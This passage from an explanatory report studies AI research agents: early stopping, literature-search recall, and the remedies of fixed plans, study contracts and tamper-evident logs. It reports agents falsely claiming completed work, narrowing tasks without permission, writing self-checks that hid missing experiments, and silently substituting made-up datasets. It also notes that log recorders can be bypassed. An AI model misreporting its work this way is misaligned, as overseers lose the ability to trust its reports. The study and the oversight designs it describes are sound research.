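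*When Should Multi-Round RAG Stop?* (2026) studies Search-R1, a model trained with reinforcement learning to search. The model made 523 searches on 200 questions, and it could already have answered correctly before 27% of those searches. On ten questions, the extra searching replaced a right answer with a wrong one. The following table shows the model's accuracy when it had to answer after a fixed number of searches.

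| Searches per question | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| 0 | 18.5% |
| 1 | 34.0% |
| 2 | 43.0% |
| 3 | 46.0% |
| 4 | 47.0% |

Each search added less than the one before, as in the detection curve from the submarine patrols. When Search-R1 chose when to stop, it averaged 2.6 searches per question and answered 46.5% of the questions correctly. Stopping at the best point for each question would have raised this to 51.5%, but finding that point required knowing the correct answers.

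To learn why agents keep searching, Zhang, Wan and colleagues (2026), in *Judged Useless, Queried Anyway*, gave agents questions that require combining two facts and, in some runs, replaced every search result with an unrelated paragraph. At each step they also asked the model, in a separate copy of the conversation, whether the latest result was useful. The models called 97% to 100% of the unrelated paragraphs useless. But after five useless results in a row, five of the seven models stopped and answered on at most 7% of questions. Claude Haiku 4.5 reached that point on 284 questions and answered only one of them. When the software forced it to answer there, it was right on 114, because it could work out the answer from what it already knew.

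The models might have kept searching because they expected later searches to succeed. To test this, Zhang, Wan and colleagues asked some of them to estimate their chances of success if they continued and if they answered immediately. At 595 points, Meta's Llama 3.1 8B estimated a better chance of success from answering immediately, but it answered at only 32 of them. Neither its judgment of the evidence nor its stated expectations explained why it kept searching.

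### How much of the literature AI tools find

*Recall* is the share of all relevant items that a search finds. Researchers estimate an AI tool's recall by asking it to repeat a careful search that people did for a published literature review, and counting how many of the same articles it finds.

In *Can Large Language Models Review the Scientific Literature?*, Al Kalbani, Schultz and colleagues (2026) used a review of 102 articles that mention the "Spanish plume", a weather pattern that brings severe storms to western Europe. They gave five tools the same instructions, which named the databases to search, and chose maximum effort where a product offered that setting. They later repeated the search with two of the tools while logged in to a university library.

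| Tool | Model | Articles found without controlled access | Articles found with library login |
|---|---|---|---|
| Codex | GPT-5.6 Sol | 42 (41%) | 82 (80%) |
| ChatGPT Deep Research | GPT-5.6 Sol | 40 (39%) | Not tested |
| Gemini Deep Research | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 16 (16%) | Not tested |
| Claude Code | Claude Opus 5 | 15 (15%) | 79 (77%) |
| Claude web interface | Claude Opus 5 | 7 (7%) | Not tested |

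Together, the five tools found 57 articles in the first search. Each tool missed substantial articles as well as minor ones, finding only 4 to 12 of the 18 that discussed the weather pattern in any depth. Gemini reported 35 relevant articles but named only 16, so nobody could check the other 19.

These figures can serve as the detection probability in the drug-safety example. If one record were as hard to find as the average article, a null report from Codex would lower the estimated risk from a prior of 40% to 28% without the library login and to 12% with it.

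Medical studies have found similar gaps. In *Comparison of Elicit AI and Traditional Literature Searching in Evidence Syntheses*, Lau and Golder (2025) repeated four reviews with Elicit Pro, a commercial research tool. Its recall averaged 39.5%, compared with 94.5% for the original searches. But 42% of the studies it returned were relevant, compared with 8% in the original searches, so a reader who looked only at its results might think it had searched well. It also found some relevant studies that the original searches had missed, so a published review is an imperfect standard.

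*Comparative evaluation of artificial intelligence–assisted literature search tools* reports that five tools, including the ordinary medical database PubMed, together missed 26 of the 59 studies in four cardiology reviews. The researchers took only about ten results per query, so this is weak evidence of when agents choose to stop. Results also vary by subject. In tests from November 2024, *Use of Artificial Intelligence‐Based Platforms to Support Searches in Evidence Synthesis Studies* found that several AI platforms together located most of the relevant journal articles for one medical review, but a smaller share for a review of observational studies.

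### What moves the stopping point

A higher effort setting helps, but not reliably. In the trial runs for the shadow evaluations, Opus 4.8 worked on the same two questions with its reasoning switched off. It skimmed the literature, wrote much worse papers and finished within a few days. With extra-high reasoning it did better in all three respects, but still tended to commit too early. The shopping agent that never left the first page was also running at high effort, and the tool that found 7 of 102 articles was running at its maximum effort setting.

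When a provider lowers the default effort setting, users may notice worse work without knowing why, as happened with Claude Code in March 2026.

The wording of a request can matter more than the amount of work. *Chained Prompting for Better Systematic Review Search Strategies* (2026) had a language model write database searches for 81 medical reviews. The searches found 62% of the right articles on average, and 18 found none of them. With a redesigned prompt for identifying the key elements of each review question, such as the patients and the treatment, the average rose to 87% and only three searches found none. The test left out reviews whose searches returned more than 1,000 articles, and those reviews may be harder.

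Instructions about when to stop have less predictable effects. Zhang, Wan and colleagues told models that they could answer from memory. Two of the small models hardly changed, but Qwen3-8B began answering before it had seen any real evidence, doing so on 55% of the questions where the search tool recovered after three failures. The researchers also told models to stop after five useless results in a row, but only two of the four open models followed the rule even partly. The rule worked when software enforced it by allowing the agent only to answer, and Haiku's overall success rate rose from 50% to 60%.

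Showing an agent its budget can lead it to use the whole budget before answering. When the search tool was broken, the small models, given a limit of eight actions and a visible counter, gave most of their answers on the last action. When the limit doubled to 16, they waited until the sixteenth, made about twice as many tool calls and were no more successful. The agents in the shadow evaluations could also see their budgets but stopped well short of them.

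The most direct remedy is to restart an agent that stops. According to the public leaderboard for PostTrainBench, a test in which agents train small language models, someone had to prompt GPT-5.5 to continue each time it stopped early. *Into the Unknown*, another benchmark, relaunched its agents up to five times. In *Search Discipline for Long-Horizon Research Agents*, a program outside the agent rejected a seemingly finished result and made the agent try combinations it had skipped. The agent still kept its original method, but had better grounds for doing so.

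Developers can also decide how much evidence is enough before the search begins. The system in *Don't Stop Early* (2026) sets conditions for each research step in advance, and its agents gather evidence until they meet them. How well this works depends on how specific the conditions are. If the drug-safety team's condition were "search for both drugs", two searches for generic names would satisfy it.

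### Unwilling, unable or mistaken

An agent that stops early may be unable to go further, may wrongly believe that it has done enough, or may have learned to avoid the effort of searching. Researchers can tell these causes apart only by changing one while holding the others fixed.

With the same prompt, Claude Code found 15 articles without a library login and more than five times as many with one. Much of the shortfall came from a lack of access, though someone who saw only the first 15 articles might have blamed a lack of effort. Without the login, Claude Code found none of the 11 articles from the American Meteorological Society's journals, which become free to read after a year, because the society's website refused its automated requests. Access doesn't explain the whole shortfall, since even with the login Claude Code found only 39% of the articles published before 2000, while Codex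 found 72%.

To test for poor judgment, Zhang, Wan and colleagues asked models what they thought of the evidence and compared the answers with what the models did next. The models judged the results correctly but did not act on those judgments. Other agents go wrong earlier. *Explore Before Committing* (2026) classifies failed runs by the first mistake the agent could not recover from. On BrowseComp, the test of hard-to-find facts, about 78% of failures began before the agent had found a reliable direction for its search, so more searches in the wrong direction would not have helped.

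Unwillingness to search is the hardest reason for stopping to establish. Testing for it requires changing what the agent gains or loses by searching, without changing what it knows or can reach. Malenfant's games did this, and several models searched less as the points deducted for each query increased. But when Zhang, Wan and colleagues added a price per search to the stated budget, the small models still answered at the deadline.

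The shadow evaluations did not vary the agents' rewards, so they cannot show whether the agents were unwilling to do more. Kirgis and colleagues disagree among themselves about whether the cause was a lack of creativity, poor judgment or a tendency to get stuck on early conclusions. In the run with GPT-5.6 Sol, restarting the agent made it use its whole budget, but it still ran experiments that were too small. This is some evidence against simple unwillingness, though that run also used a different model and different software.

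### Time and tokens as signs of thoroughness

The two attempts to answer the TabPFN question cost $1,235 and $3,000, and both failed. A principal who saw only the bills would have thought the second search was more than twice as thorough. The small models with a broken search tool likewise doubled their activity when their budget doubled, but gained no more information.

Part of an agent's bill may not pay for new work. In preliminary runs for the materials-discovery experiment, 59% of the cost came from cache reads, in which the model processes earlier text that the provider has stored. An agent with a long history can therefore run up a large bill by reprocessing the same text at every step.

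A search that takes little effort can also be more thorough than one that takes a lot, if it looks in the right place. When Al Kalbani and colleagues searched for the exact phrase "Spanish plume", Web of Science returned 11 results and Google Scholar 183. Web of Science covers only titles, abstracts and keywords, while Google Scholar covers the full text. An agent could put a lot of effort into reading all 11 results and still miss most of the literature.

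## How often AI agents misreport the work they did

An agent that stops early can still be useful if it accurately reports how far it got. To find out how often agents report accurately, researchers have to compare each report with the code, logs and result files the agent left behind. Most of the evidence comes from agents that wrote whole scientific papers, which contain many statements to check.

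### Papers compared with their records

Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Into the Unknown*, made this comparison for 135 papers. They asked ten scientists, nearly all current or former staff of US national laboratories, to propose follow-ups to their own work that nobody had published. This produced 15 open problems in fields such as quantum computing, plasma physics and materials science. An agent could work on all of them using only a computer. One is to find how much hardware noise a quantum computing method can tolerate before its output fails.

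Nine agents worked on all 15 problems at their maximum reasoning effort. They had no time limit, and software relaunched any that stopped with unfinished work. Each agent submitted a paper, its code and its logs. The task description gave the agents the rules of conduct that graders would check, including that every number in the paper must trace to an entry in the logs.

A language model then graded each submission against three lists, which covered integrity, completeness, and the standard the scientist had set. To pass, a submission had to satisfy every item on all three. None did, and 114 of the 135 (84%) failed the integrity list. The 21 that passed it came from only three agents.

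| Agent | Papers passing every integrity check (of 15) | Papers passing at least 90% of them | Share of all checks passed | Papers with a false claim of completed work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 | 13 | 97.8% | 1 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 6 | 9 | 88.7% | 4 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 4 | 9 | 90.4% | 2 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | 66.5% | 9 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0 | 0 | 65.3% | 9 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 0 | 0 | 64.6% | 9 |
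| Claude Opus 5 | 0 | 0 | 59.5% | 11 |
| Kimi K3 | 0 | 0 | 57.4% | 12 |
| GLM-5.3 | 0 | 0 | 54.4% | 11 |

The faults that count as failing on integrity vary widely in seriousness, and many submissions had several of them. In 90 submissions the paper's description of the method did not match the code, and in 85 the reported numbers contradicted the recorded evidence. In 68, or half of all submissions, the agent claimed to have completed work that it had not done. In 23, it had used data during development that it should have kept for the final test, and in 15 it misreported the results of the older method it was trying to beat. Only two submissions presented numbers typed into the code as if the code had computed them.

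Lee and colleagues also read the traces of 64 submissions to see how the faults arose. In 21 of them, the agent narrowed the task without permission, by running fewer experiments, making an easier comparison or pursuing a smaller aim. Researchers often have good reasons to narrow a project, and this is a misreport only if the paper still describes the original plan.

A much more common fault, found in 58 of the 64, was treating a limited check as proof that the work was finished. Claude Fable 5 planned to test four families of mathematical functions at two settings, but its launch script included them at only one. It then wrote a program to check that every experiment had run, but the program checked against the launch script's list instead of the original plan. The program reported 41 of 41 runs complete, although four planned experiments had never started.

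On a materials science problem, GPT-5.6 Sol instead acknowledged that its method had missed a target and had done worse than the older method on all three additional materials, and it made these results the focus of its paper. Lee and colleagues count this as a failure because the agent gave up on the objective when it could have tried something else. But a principal who read the paper would at least know where the work had fallen short.

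Smaller studies describe the same habits. In *Why LLMs Aren't Scientists Yet*, Trehan and Chopra (2026) had agents built on 2025 models attempt four machine-learning papers from start to finish. In one attempt, the agent ran into computing limits after 1% of the training steps and replaced the method it was supposed to test with a simpler, standard one. The agents also tended to announce success despite obvious failures. One declared its hypothesis validated because its method matched the baseline (the existing method used for comparison), even though the baseline was scoring less than a tenth of its published result. Four attempts are too few to estimate how often this happens, and three of them failed before producing a paper.

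### Whether longer runs are more honest

Slower agents generally passed fewer integrity checks than faster agents on the same problem, mostly because the slowest agents were also among the weakest. When Lee and colleagues compared each agent's long runs with its own short ones, they found no relationship between run length and checks passed.

*Beyond fabrication* (Alfaqeeh, Horani and colleagues, 2026) reanalysed the same 135 submissions and reached the same conclusion by another method. Runs that passed the integrity list took a median of 2.3 hours, and runs that failed took 9.2. The difference disappeared after adjusting for the agent and the problem. GPT-6 Astra's median run took 1.3 hours and DeepSeek V4 Pro's took 19.5. A long run is therefore not evidence of an accurate report, and the earlier finding about the agent's bill and the thoroughness of its search was similar.

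### Astra as judge and contestant

GPT-6 Astra graded all these submissions and also ranked first. It may have favored its own work or made mistakes, and any errors are magnified because a single failed item fails the whole paper. Each submission faced about 18 integrity checks on average. If GPT-6 Astra wrongly failed 3% of checks at random, an entirely honest paper would fail about 40% of the time.

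Lee and colleagues reduced such errors by grading every submission four times and passing an item only if it passed in at least three of the four gradings. They also count the papers that passed at least 90% of their checks. By that standard, Astra's total rises from 11 papers to 13, and Sol and Opus 5.5 reach nine each. The strict rule may have failed some sound papers by these three agents. It does not explain the results of the other six agents, which failed between a third and almost half of their checks and had no paper that reached 90%.

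To test the judge's accuracy, Lee and colleagues had scientists read AI-written follow-ups to their own papers without knowing which agent had written them. The scientists made 41 judgments about whether a paper had achieved its aim, and the judge agreed with all of them. They also named 133 major weaknesses. The grading lists covered 94% of these, and the judge agreed with the scientists on 83% of those covered. This is good evidence that the judge can assess whether a paper succeeded. But the scientists were not asked to compare a paper with its logs, so the test provides little evidence about the accuracy of the integrity verdicts.

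Those verdicts depend partly on the grader. Alfaqeeh and colleagues had Claude Opus 5.5 grade 30 of the submissions with the same instructions and lists. Opus passed 12 on integrity, while Astra had passed six. Opus passed seven papers that Astra had failed and failed one that Astra had passed. Both judges failed 17 of the 30. If Opus had reversed Astra's verdicts at the same rates across all 135 submissions, about 62% would have failed instead of 84%. This is a rough projection from a small sample, and nobody has determined which judge was right about the disputed papers.

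There is little sign that Astra won by favoring its own work. Both judges found the fewest faults in OpenAI's agents, more in Anthropic's and the most in the three with freely available parameters. Opus failed OpenAI's agents on 1.3% of checks, compared with 3.5% for Astra. The judges differed most on Anthropic's agents, which Astra failed on 16.7% of checks and Opus on 8.1%. That could mean that Opus favors models from its own company, but with only 30 submissions the difference could easily be due to chance.

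### Invented numbers and misplaced ones

When a number in a paper is unsupported, the agent may have made it up or attached a real result to the wrong experiment. To tell these apart, Alfaqeeh and colleagues examined 256 numbers from 18 of the submissions by hand. They set aside 45 that were settings rather than results, or that their software had extracted by mistake. Of the other 211, they traced 158 to a result that matched the paper's description. Another 47 appeared in the agent's files only in connection with something else, and they could not find the remaining six.

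By this count, 89% of the 53 unsupported numbers were genuine but misplaced. The sample included, by design, many numbers that an automated checker had already confirmed, and correcting for this lowers the share to 81%. A similar correction suggests that roughly a quarter to a third of the numbers in these papers lacked proper support.

In one case, the agent reported a standard deviation, which measures how much results vary, as an average error. In others, it reported the result of a single run as the average of three, or the older method's score as its own method's. The agent may have computed some of the six missing numbers without saving them, and others came from earlier publications, so Alfaqeeh and colleagues do not call any of the six a fabrication.

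They conclude that agents mostly did the work and then reported it inaccurately. The official judge's records offer some support. Checks that the paper matched the code failed 52% of the time, while checks for made-up values typed into the code failed 1%. Many of the mismatches were small. One agent reported 400 rounds of training when the logs showed 320, and another claimed ten repetitions of an experiment when it had run nine.

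But the hand labels are weaker evidence against invention than they appear, because the agents' files contain so many numbers that an invented one will often match something by coincidence. Alfaqeeh and colleagues changed reported numbers slightly to make them wrong, and found that 88% of the altered numbers still occurred somewhere in the agent's files. If agents had invented all 53 unsupported numbers, about 88% of them might still have looked misplaced rather than invented. Altered numbers stay close to genuine ones, though, so they may match more often than pure inventions would. One agent reported that its method increased one measure of computing use by a factor of 1.57, and the only match in its files was a line recording that a step had taken 1.57 seconds. The agent could have misplaced that number, or invented one that happened to match.

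The labels also cover only numbers, so they can miss a sentence describing an experiment that never took place. The official judge found false claims of completed work in half of all submissions. The misplaced numbers are therefore not evidence that the agents had usually done everything they described.

Two members of the research team labeled the numbers. They agreed on 94% of the 48 numbers that both labeled, after one of them had revised four labels that broke the written rules. The same person had earlier relabeled 20 numbers without seeing the first labels. Fifteen labels stayed the same, and all five changes were to "wrong source", so the true share of unsupported numbers may be somewhat higher.

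Alfaqeeh and colleagues also wrote a program that traces numbers without using a language model. It looks for a result whose label shares words with the sentence or table in the paper, and checks that slightly different numbers would not have matched as well. It confirmed 85 of the 211 numbers, and the human labelers agreed on 78 of these (92%). A number it fails to confirm isn't necessarily wrong, because people could trace more than half of the unconfirmed ones by hand. Claude Opus 5.5, given the same evidence as the human labelers, recognized far more of the supported numbers than the program did, but it also accepted 36% of the unsupported ones, compared with 13% for the program.

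The program ranks the agents without using an AI model as judge. Across the 99 submissions it could process, it confirmed an average of 76% of the numbers in Astra's papers and 63% in Sol's, compared with 8% to 17% for each of the other seven agents. This is consistent with the judges rating OpenAI's agents the most accurate, though the 76% figure is based on only four of Astra's papers.

The judge passed Opus 5.5 on 90% of integrity checks, but the program confirmed only 14% of its numbers. Alfaqeeh and colleagues suggest that the judge looked mainly at a few headline figures in each paper, which Opus 5.5 usually got right, and not at the many others. They would need more hand-labeled numbers from this agent to confirm this. If they are right, a principal who checks only the main result in a report will learn little about the rest.

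### Substituted data and the best of several results

An earlier study, *The More You Automate, the Less You See* (Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah, 2025), tested Agent Laboratory and AI Scientist v2, two systems that plan experiments, run them and write papers about the results. The task was designed to expose particular kinds of misconduct. It used a newly invented puzzle, in which a hidden rule accepts or rejects sequences of colored shapes, so that neither system could know the answers from its training data.

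In one experiment, researchers tested two AI research systems, Agent Laboratory and AI Scientist v2, after secretly changing 20% or 30% of the correct answers in the test data at random. A system that learned the rule perfectly would then score about 80% or 70%, and a much higher score would suggest that it had looked at the test answers. The researchers found no sign that either system had done this. But when they inspected the code, they found that Agent Laboratory had used only part of the data in one of its 20 runs and had made up its own dataset in another. Neither of the resulting papers mentioned this. The reason given in the logs for making up the data was faster training or prototyping. AI Scientist v2 used reduced or made-up datasets in five runs, and its papers sometimes failed to disclose this.

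The second experiment tested how the systems choose which result to report. Luo and colleagues took five versions of a project from each system's own logs, ranked from best to worst. They reversed the test scores, so that the version with the best results in training and validation (the trials used to choose among methods) now had the worst test score. Both systems systematically favored versions with high test scores, even when the other results were weak. Researchers are supposed to use test data only once, after choosing a method. Picking the version with the best test score makes the method look better than it is, like repeating an experiment and publishing only the best result.

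This bias comes from the design of the systems, whose selection mechanisms have access to the test scores. It would occur even if the language model accurately described the version it was given. The paper also found that the agents substituted data, apparently for convenience, and did not always disclose it. It found no evidence that either system deliberately reported only the measures that made it look good. Shah presented the findings at a conference on research integrity in Vancouver in May 2026. According to NDTV's *New Study Claims AI Agents May Be "Skilled" Researchers*, he made the broader claim that the agents fabricated results when experiments didn't go as expected.

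Samuel Schmidgall, who helped develop Agent Laboratory, told reporters that the core findings were "worth taking seriously" and that such tools already carry warnings about the need for human oversight. Jeff Clune, speaking for his fellow developers of AI Scientist, said they do not recommend publishing its output as it is.

Both systems are old by the standards of late 2026. Luo and colleagues had to replace AI Scientist v2's code-writing model because its provider had withdrawn it. But selective reporting has not disappeared with newer models. Alfaqeeh and colleagues cite InnovationEval, a 2026 test by the research organization Epoch AI, in which agents ran many nearly identical training runs, submitted the best result for each dataset, and mentioned this only in passing or not at all.

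### Applying these rates to an ordinary request

These studies count different things, so similar rates may not mean the same thing. Lee and colleagues report that roughly 80% of the coding-agent tasks in MLR-Bench, an earlier benchmark, had fabricated or invalidated results. Their own figure is 84%, but it includes papers whose only fault was a mismatch between the text and the code. Their narrower measure, false claims of completed work, gives a rate of 50%. Counted per integrity check instead of per paper, the rate is about 20%.

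An agent could fail most integrity reviews of its research papers and still answer simple requests accurately, because a paper contains more statements that could be wrong. Suppose an agent gets 5% of its statements about its work wrong, and the errors are independent. A report with one such statement is wrong 5% of the time, while a paper with 20 of them contains at least one error 64% of the time.

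Ordinary requests are also usually easier. The 15 problems had no known solution, and the agents had to submit a paper whether or not they had succeeded, which gave them a reason to describe intended work as if they had done it. An agent that can finish the task has less reason to do this. But the benchmark agents ran at maximum effort and had written rules about honest reporting, advantages that most users don't give their agents. An agent at a lower setting, without such rules, might do worse. None of these studies measured the net effect of these differences, so there is no sound way to convert the 84% into a rate for everyday work.

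The importance of model choice does carry over. Claude Opus 5 claimed work it had not completed in 11 of 15 papers, and its successor, Opus 5.5, did so in two. A principal should therefore look for figures on the exact model in use and expect them to go out of date within months.

Reading the report more carefully is a poor substitute for such figures. When Luo and colleagues asked a language model to identify flawed research from the finished paper alone, it was right 51% of the time, about the same as guessing. When it also had the logs and code, it was right 74% of the time.

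These studies all tested for faults in what agents wrote or how they produced it, and none measured how much an honest search had missed. If Astra told the drug-safety team which drug names it had searched for, its record in these tests would be a reason to believe the list, but not a reason to assume that B's brand name was on it.

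## Fixing the plan beforehand and keeping records of the run

The drug-safety team can write B's brand name into the instructions, along with everything else the search must cover, instead of relying on the agent to think of it. The team can then compare a log of the run with that list. Without the list, the log is hard to judge. If it shows two searches for generic names and the team never said what it wanted, nobody can say the agent broke its instructions.

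### A plan for the drug search

The plan could be as short as this:

1. Cover all 10,000 records, including scanned pages. List every file that will not open or whose text is unreadable.
2. Search for every generic name, brand name and abbreviation on the attached list, and for misspellings that differ from them by one or two letters.
3. Read every record that mentions either drug.
4. Count as a find any record of a harmful effect in a patient who was taking both drugs, even if the writer did not blame the combination. Give the record number and quote the relevant words. List doubtful cases separately.
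5. Stop when steps 1 to 3 are complete or when spending reaches $50. If the money runs out first, mark the report "incomplete" and list what remains.
6. You may add drug names that you come across in the records. Do not drop a name, a source or a step without asking. Report every change, when you made it and why.

The report "none found, plan completed" implies that the agent searched for every name on the list, which "none found" alone does not. The team can check that against a log, so an agent that stops early must either admit it or make a false statement that the team can detect.

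Item 4 prevents the agent from changing its definition of an interaction after it has seen the records. Item 6 addresses the cases Lee and colleagues found in which an agent narrowed its task without authorization. In one case, the agent's own check overlooked four missing experiments, which a list the agent could not edit would have revealed.

The agent can draft the plan, but a pharmacist should supply the drug names and approve the final version. In *Vibe Econometrics and the Analysis Contract*, a working paper on AI-assisted causal analysis, Ashton (2026) warns that an AI asked whether the data suit the chosen method may confidently say yes, because the question signals the answer the analyst wants. Ashton therefore considers committing to a plan in advance necessary but not sufficient, and would add mechanical checks and a reviewer who tries to find fault.

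### Study contracts

Waks and Glocker (2026), in *What Output-Only Review Cannot Verify*, propose a formal version of such a plan, called a study contract. It has eight parts:

$$C = (Q, D, A, M, R, O, H, \Pi)$$

*Q* states the question and the broadest claim the study may make, *D* identifies the data, *A* lists the methods or treatments to compare, and *M* gives the measures and decision rules. *R* lists every run that should take place, *O* specifies the evidence each claim needs, and *H* records who approved what. Π lists the changes the agent may make on its own. The agent can read the contract and propose revisions, but only a person whose identity the system has checked can approve them. Any later edit voids the approval.

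The list of runs guards against failed runs being left out of the results. If the plan has 24 runs and only 20 succeed, a paper that reports those 20 may be consistent, even though the other four might have changed its conclusion. Under the contract, the agent must account for all 24, and a run it tries three times still counts as one.

Some breaches can't be detected from the report alone. Two hospitals could receive identical reports of a search for generic names only, when one had asked for a quick look and the other for a search covering every brand name. The report would meet the first contract and breach the second. No reviewer, however capable, could tell which hospital's report was in breach without knowing the contracts.

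To see which faults reviewers can detect without the contract, Waks and Glocker prepared eight pairs of study packages, each pair consisting of a clean version and a version with a planted fault. They gave the packages one at a time to 18 language models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic.

| Planted fault | Models that flagged it (of 18) |
|---|---|
| Software or specification differs from the approved version | 18 |
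| Compared methods received unequal budgets | 17 |
| Claim extends beyond the data | 17 |
| Files needed to repeat the study are missing from its file list | 17 |
| Agent ran a different workload from the approved one | 16 |
| Results file differs from its recorded fingerprint | 16 |
| No statement of how the data were split | 2 |
| Required results file is absent | 1 |

The models caught faults that left a visible conflict or an incomplete file list in the package. They rarely flagged the last two faults, where something was missing and they had no approved requirement to check the package against. A program that had the approved contract caught all eight faults and raised no false alarms.

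This comparison doesn't show that the program judges better, because it had information the models lacked and a rule written for each fault. Waks and Glocker also wrote the test cases themselves, and their paper has not been peer reviewed. They told the models to abstain when a package contained too little information, and no model declared a faulty package clean. But the models also abstained in 63 of their 144 judgments of clean packages, so a principal who relied on them would often get no verdict.

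### Preregistration

An agent analysing data can complete every step and still mislead by trying many versions of the analysis and reporting only the most impressive one. Psychologists and economists responded to this problem by adopting preregistration, in which researchers publicly commit to their hypotheses, methods and analysis before they collect data. *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents* (Vaccaro, 2026) states that preregistered studies tend to report smaller effects and more null results, which is what less selective reporting would produce.

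Vaccaro writes about experiments in which AI agents are the participants. A simulation in the paper tested whether language models show anchoring, the tendency of an estimate to move toward a number mentioned beforehand. Across 2,430 combinations of model, prompt and analysis choices, the results ranged from strongly positive to strongly negative, so a researcher could have picked a combination that showed human-like anchoring, none at all, or the reverse.

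An agent that does the analysis has the same freedom and can use it faster. Ashton calls this "invisible forking". The AI can produce a new version of an analysis in seconds and keeps no memory of earlier versions from one prompt to the next. In conversation, each attempt looks like an improvement on the last, though it is actually another draw from the possible results.

Much of Vaccaro's template would also suit agents' work. It has researchers record the exact model version, the full prompt, the main outcome, the statistical test, the rules for excluding data and the limit on retries. They also disclose pilot work, such as fifteen prompts tried before the registered one. Ashton would also have them state what result would count against the claim. If the drug team wanted to know how many patients on both drugs had a serious bleed, it would define "serious" and decide which patients to exclude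 before the agent saw the data. The agent could still explore other versions if it labelled them exploratory. Correcting the statistics for discarded versions is a separate task.

Preregistration fails if the agent runs the analysis first and then writes a plan to fit the results, which also takes seconds. A time stamp proves that the plan came before the recorded run, but the agent may have done an earlier run that it didn't record. The team can prevent this by withholding the data until it has approved the plan.

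### What a plan costs

Fixing the plan in advance takes little flexibility from the drug search, because the team knows what it is looking for, but it takes more from open-ended research. *DiscoveryAgent* (Queen, Ciucă and colleagues, 2026) describes a research system that works in rounds, with a scientist choosing the hypothesis for each. In a project on autoimmune disease, several early hypotheses failed, and the idea that became the main finding emerged only in the fifth round. It was that genes that both respond to and influence many other genes are unusually likely to have links to autoimmune disease. A plan fixed on the first day would have excluded this idea, but a separate plan for each round would have allowed it.

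Waks and Glocker propose fixing the rules for how an agent may change its plan, while leaving the plan itself open. Item 6 of the drug plan does this on a small scale by letting the agent add names but not drop them. To go beyond such rules, the agent must get new approval or present the extra work as exploratory. So far, their software enforces only the rules for starting and retrying runs. They have specified rules for early stopping but not implemented them.

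A plan also takes an expert's time, and an agent rewarded for completing approved plans might propose narrow studies that are easy to complete. Waks and Glocker have not tested whether contracts still help when agents have that incentive.

### Records that the agent does not write

To check the run against the plan, the team needs a log written by the software that executes the agent's tool calls. In *Agent Flight Recorder*, Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner (2026) built a recorder that intercepts each call. It stores the action the model proposed, any rule or person that approved it, the command that ran and the result. It also stores the sources the agent had used, the software versions, and the identity of any other agent that requested the action. In the drug search, an entry would contain the exact query and the matching record numbers, or the text of a record the agent opened.

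The recorder omits the model's reasoning, partly because some providers may forbid customers from logging it. Separate fields make the log easier to search. In a test with a planted incident, an ordinary text search for one safety check returned 79 matches, only one of them relevant, while a search by field returned just that one.

Next, each claim in the report needs a link to the entry that supports it. Rasheed, Banerjee and colleagues (2026), in *From Fluent to Verifiable*, propose storing these links as a graph that runs from sources through steps of reasoning to claims. They define two measures of its quality:

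$$\text{provenance coverage} = \frac{\text{claims with a complete path back to a source}}{\text{all claims}}$$

$$\text{provenance soundness} = \frac{\text{citations whose source supports the claim}}{\text{all citations}}$$

A source supports a claim if a score for how strongly the source implies the claim exceeds a threshold chosen for the field. If the agent reports a severe bleed in a patient on both drugs and links to record 4,127, the link raises coverage, but it lowers soundness if the patient in that record took only drug A. In an illustration with three claims and four citations, Rasheed and colleagues give a typical opaque system a coverage of 33% and a soundness of 25%.

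The paper also proposes measuring what share of the conflicts between sources the report discloses, and how many minutes an expert needs to check a claim. It argues for these measures without testing them on working agents.

Alfaqeeh and colleagues found that even a wrong number usually matches something in the agent's files, so the link has to lead to a specific output.

Rasheed and colleagues argue that even an accurate log of actions isn't enough. They cite a run in which the research system AI Scientist claimed to have made training more efficient, although its method used 23% more computation. The logs showed what had run, but evaluators needed hours to work out how the system had got from its results to that claim. Recording the agent's reasoning would help, but that record would be the agent's own account and so deserves less trust than a tool's output.

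This scheme works poorly for null claims, because the evidence for "none found" is the whole set of searches and readings. The report should therefore link to all of them and to the plan. A score for whether one text implies another can't show whether the agent searched and read enough.

### Making changes and gaps visible

Someone could alter the log after the run. Hash chains make this detectable. A hash function turns any text into a short string of fixed length, and changing even one character of the text produces a different string. Each log entry contains the hash of the entry before it:

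$$\text{entry}_i = \bigl(\text{event}_i,\ \text{hash}(\text{entry}_{i-1})\bigr)$$

If entry 212 lists 40 matching records and someone changes the 40 to 400, the hash of entry 212 no longer matches the copy stored in entry 213. Updating that copy to match changes the hash of entry 213, which then no longer matches the copy in entry 214, and so on to the end of the log.

A person who controls the whole log can rewrite these entries, so somebody else must hold one of the later hashes. Bindschaedler and colleagues combine the hashes of every 100 entries into one, link it to the previous batch and post the result on a public blockchain. They tested the system by tampering with an artificial log of 10,000 entries. The chain alone exposed edits and deletions at nine positions out of ten. It missed changes to the final entry, because no later entry contained its hash, but the batch hashes exposed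 those. Only the posted hashes exposed a second, internally consistent version of the log.

The full system added about 48 microseconds and 512 bytes per entry, and posting the hashes for 100,000 entries on a cheap network was projected to cost $2.30. A hospital that runs its own agent needs less than the full system. Bindschaedler and colleagues consider a hash chain sufficient for internal audits if it is kept in storage that nobody can overwrite. Public posting makes sense when an outside company runs the search and keeps the log, and the two sides have not agreed on a neutral party to hold the hashes.

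A valid chain can still be incomplete, because an action that bypasses the recorder leaves no entry and breaks no link. Bindschaedler and colleagues state that completeness is not one of their goals. They also warn that an attacker who has taken over the computer can write false new entries.

A plan can reveal some of these gaps. In *ClaimReceipt*, Zhu and Chang (2026) tested this with simulated hotel sales between buyer and seller agents. Before the run, Zhu and Chang signed a list of 30 planned transactions and obtained an outside time stamp for it. When they later withheld the last record, the other 29 still formed a valid chain, but the checking program compared them with the list and marked the coverage inconclusive.

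Zhu and Chang also define when the retained evidence is sufficient for a claim. Let *τ* be everything that happened in a run, *φ*(*τ*) the part that the log retains, and *c*(*τ*) whether the claim is true. The evidence is sufficient if, for any two possible runs,

$$\varphi(\tau_1)=\varphi(\tau_2)\ \Rightarrow\ c(\tau_1)=c(\tau_2)$$

A log is sufficient to check a claim if the claim is either true for every run that would leave that log or false for every one. Take the claim that none of the 212 records the agent opened describes an interaction. If the log keeps only the number 212, it is insufficient, because it would be the same whether or not those records included the nurse's note that describes an interaction. Keeping the text of each record solves this.

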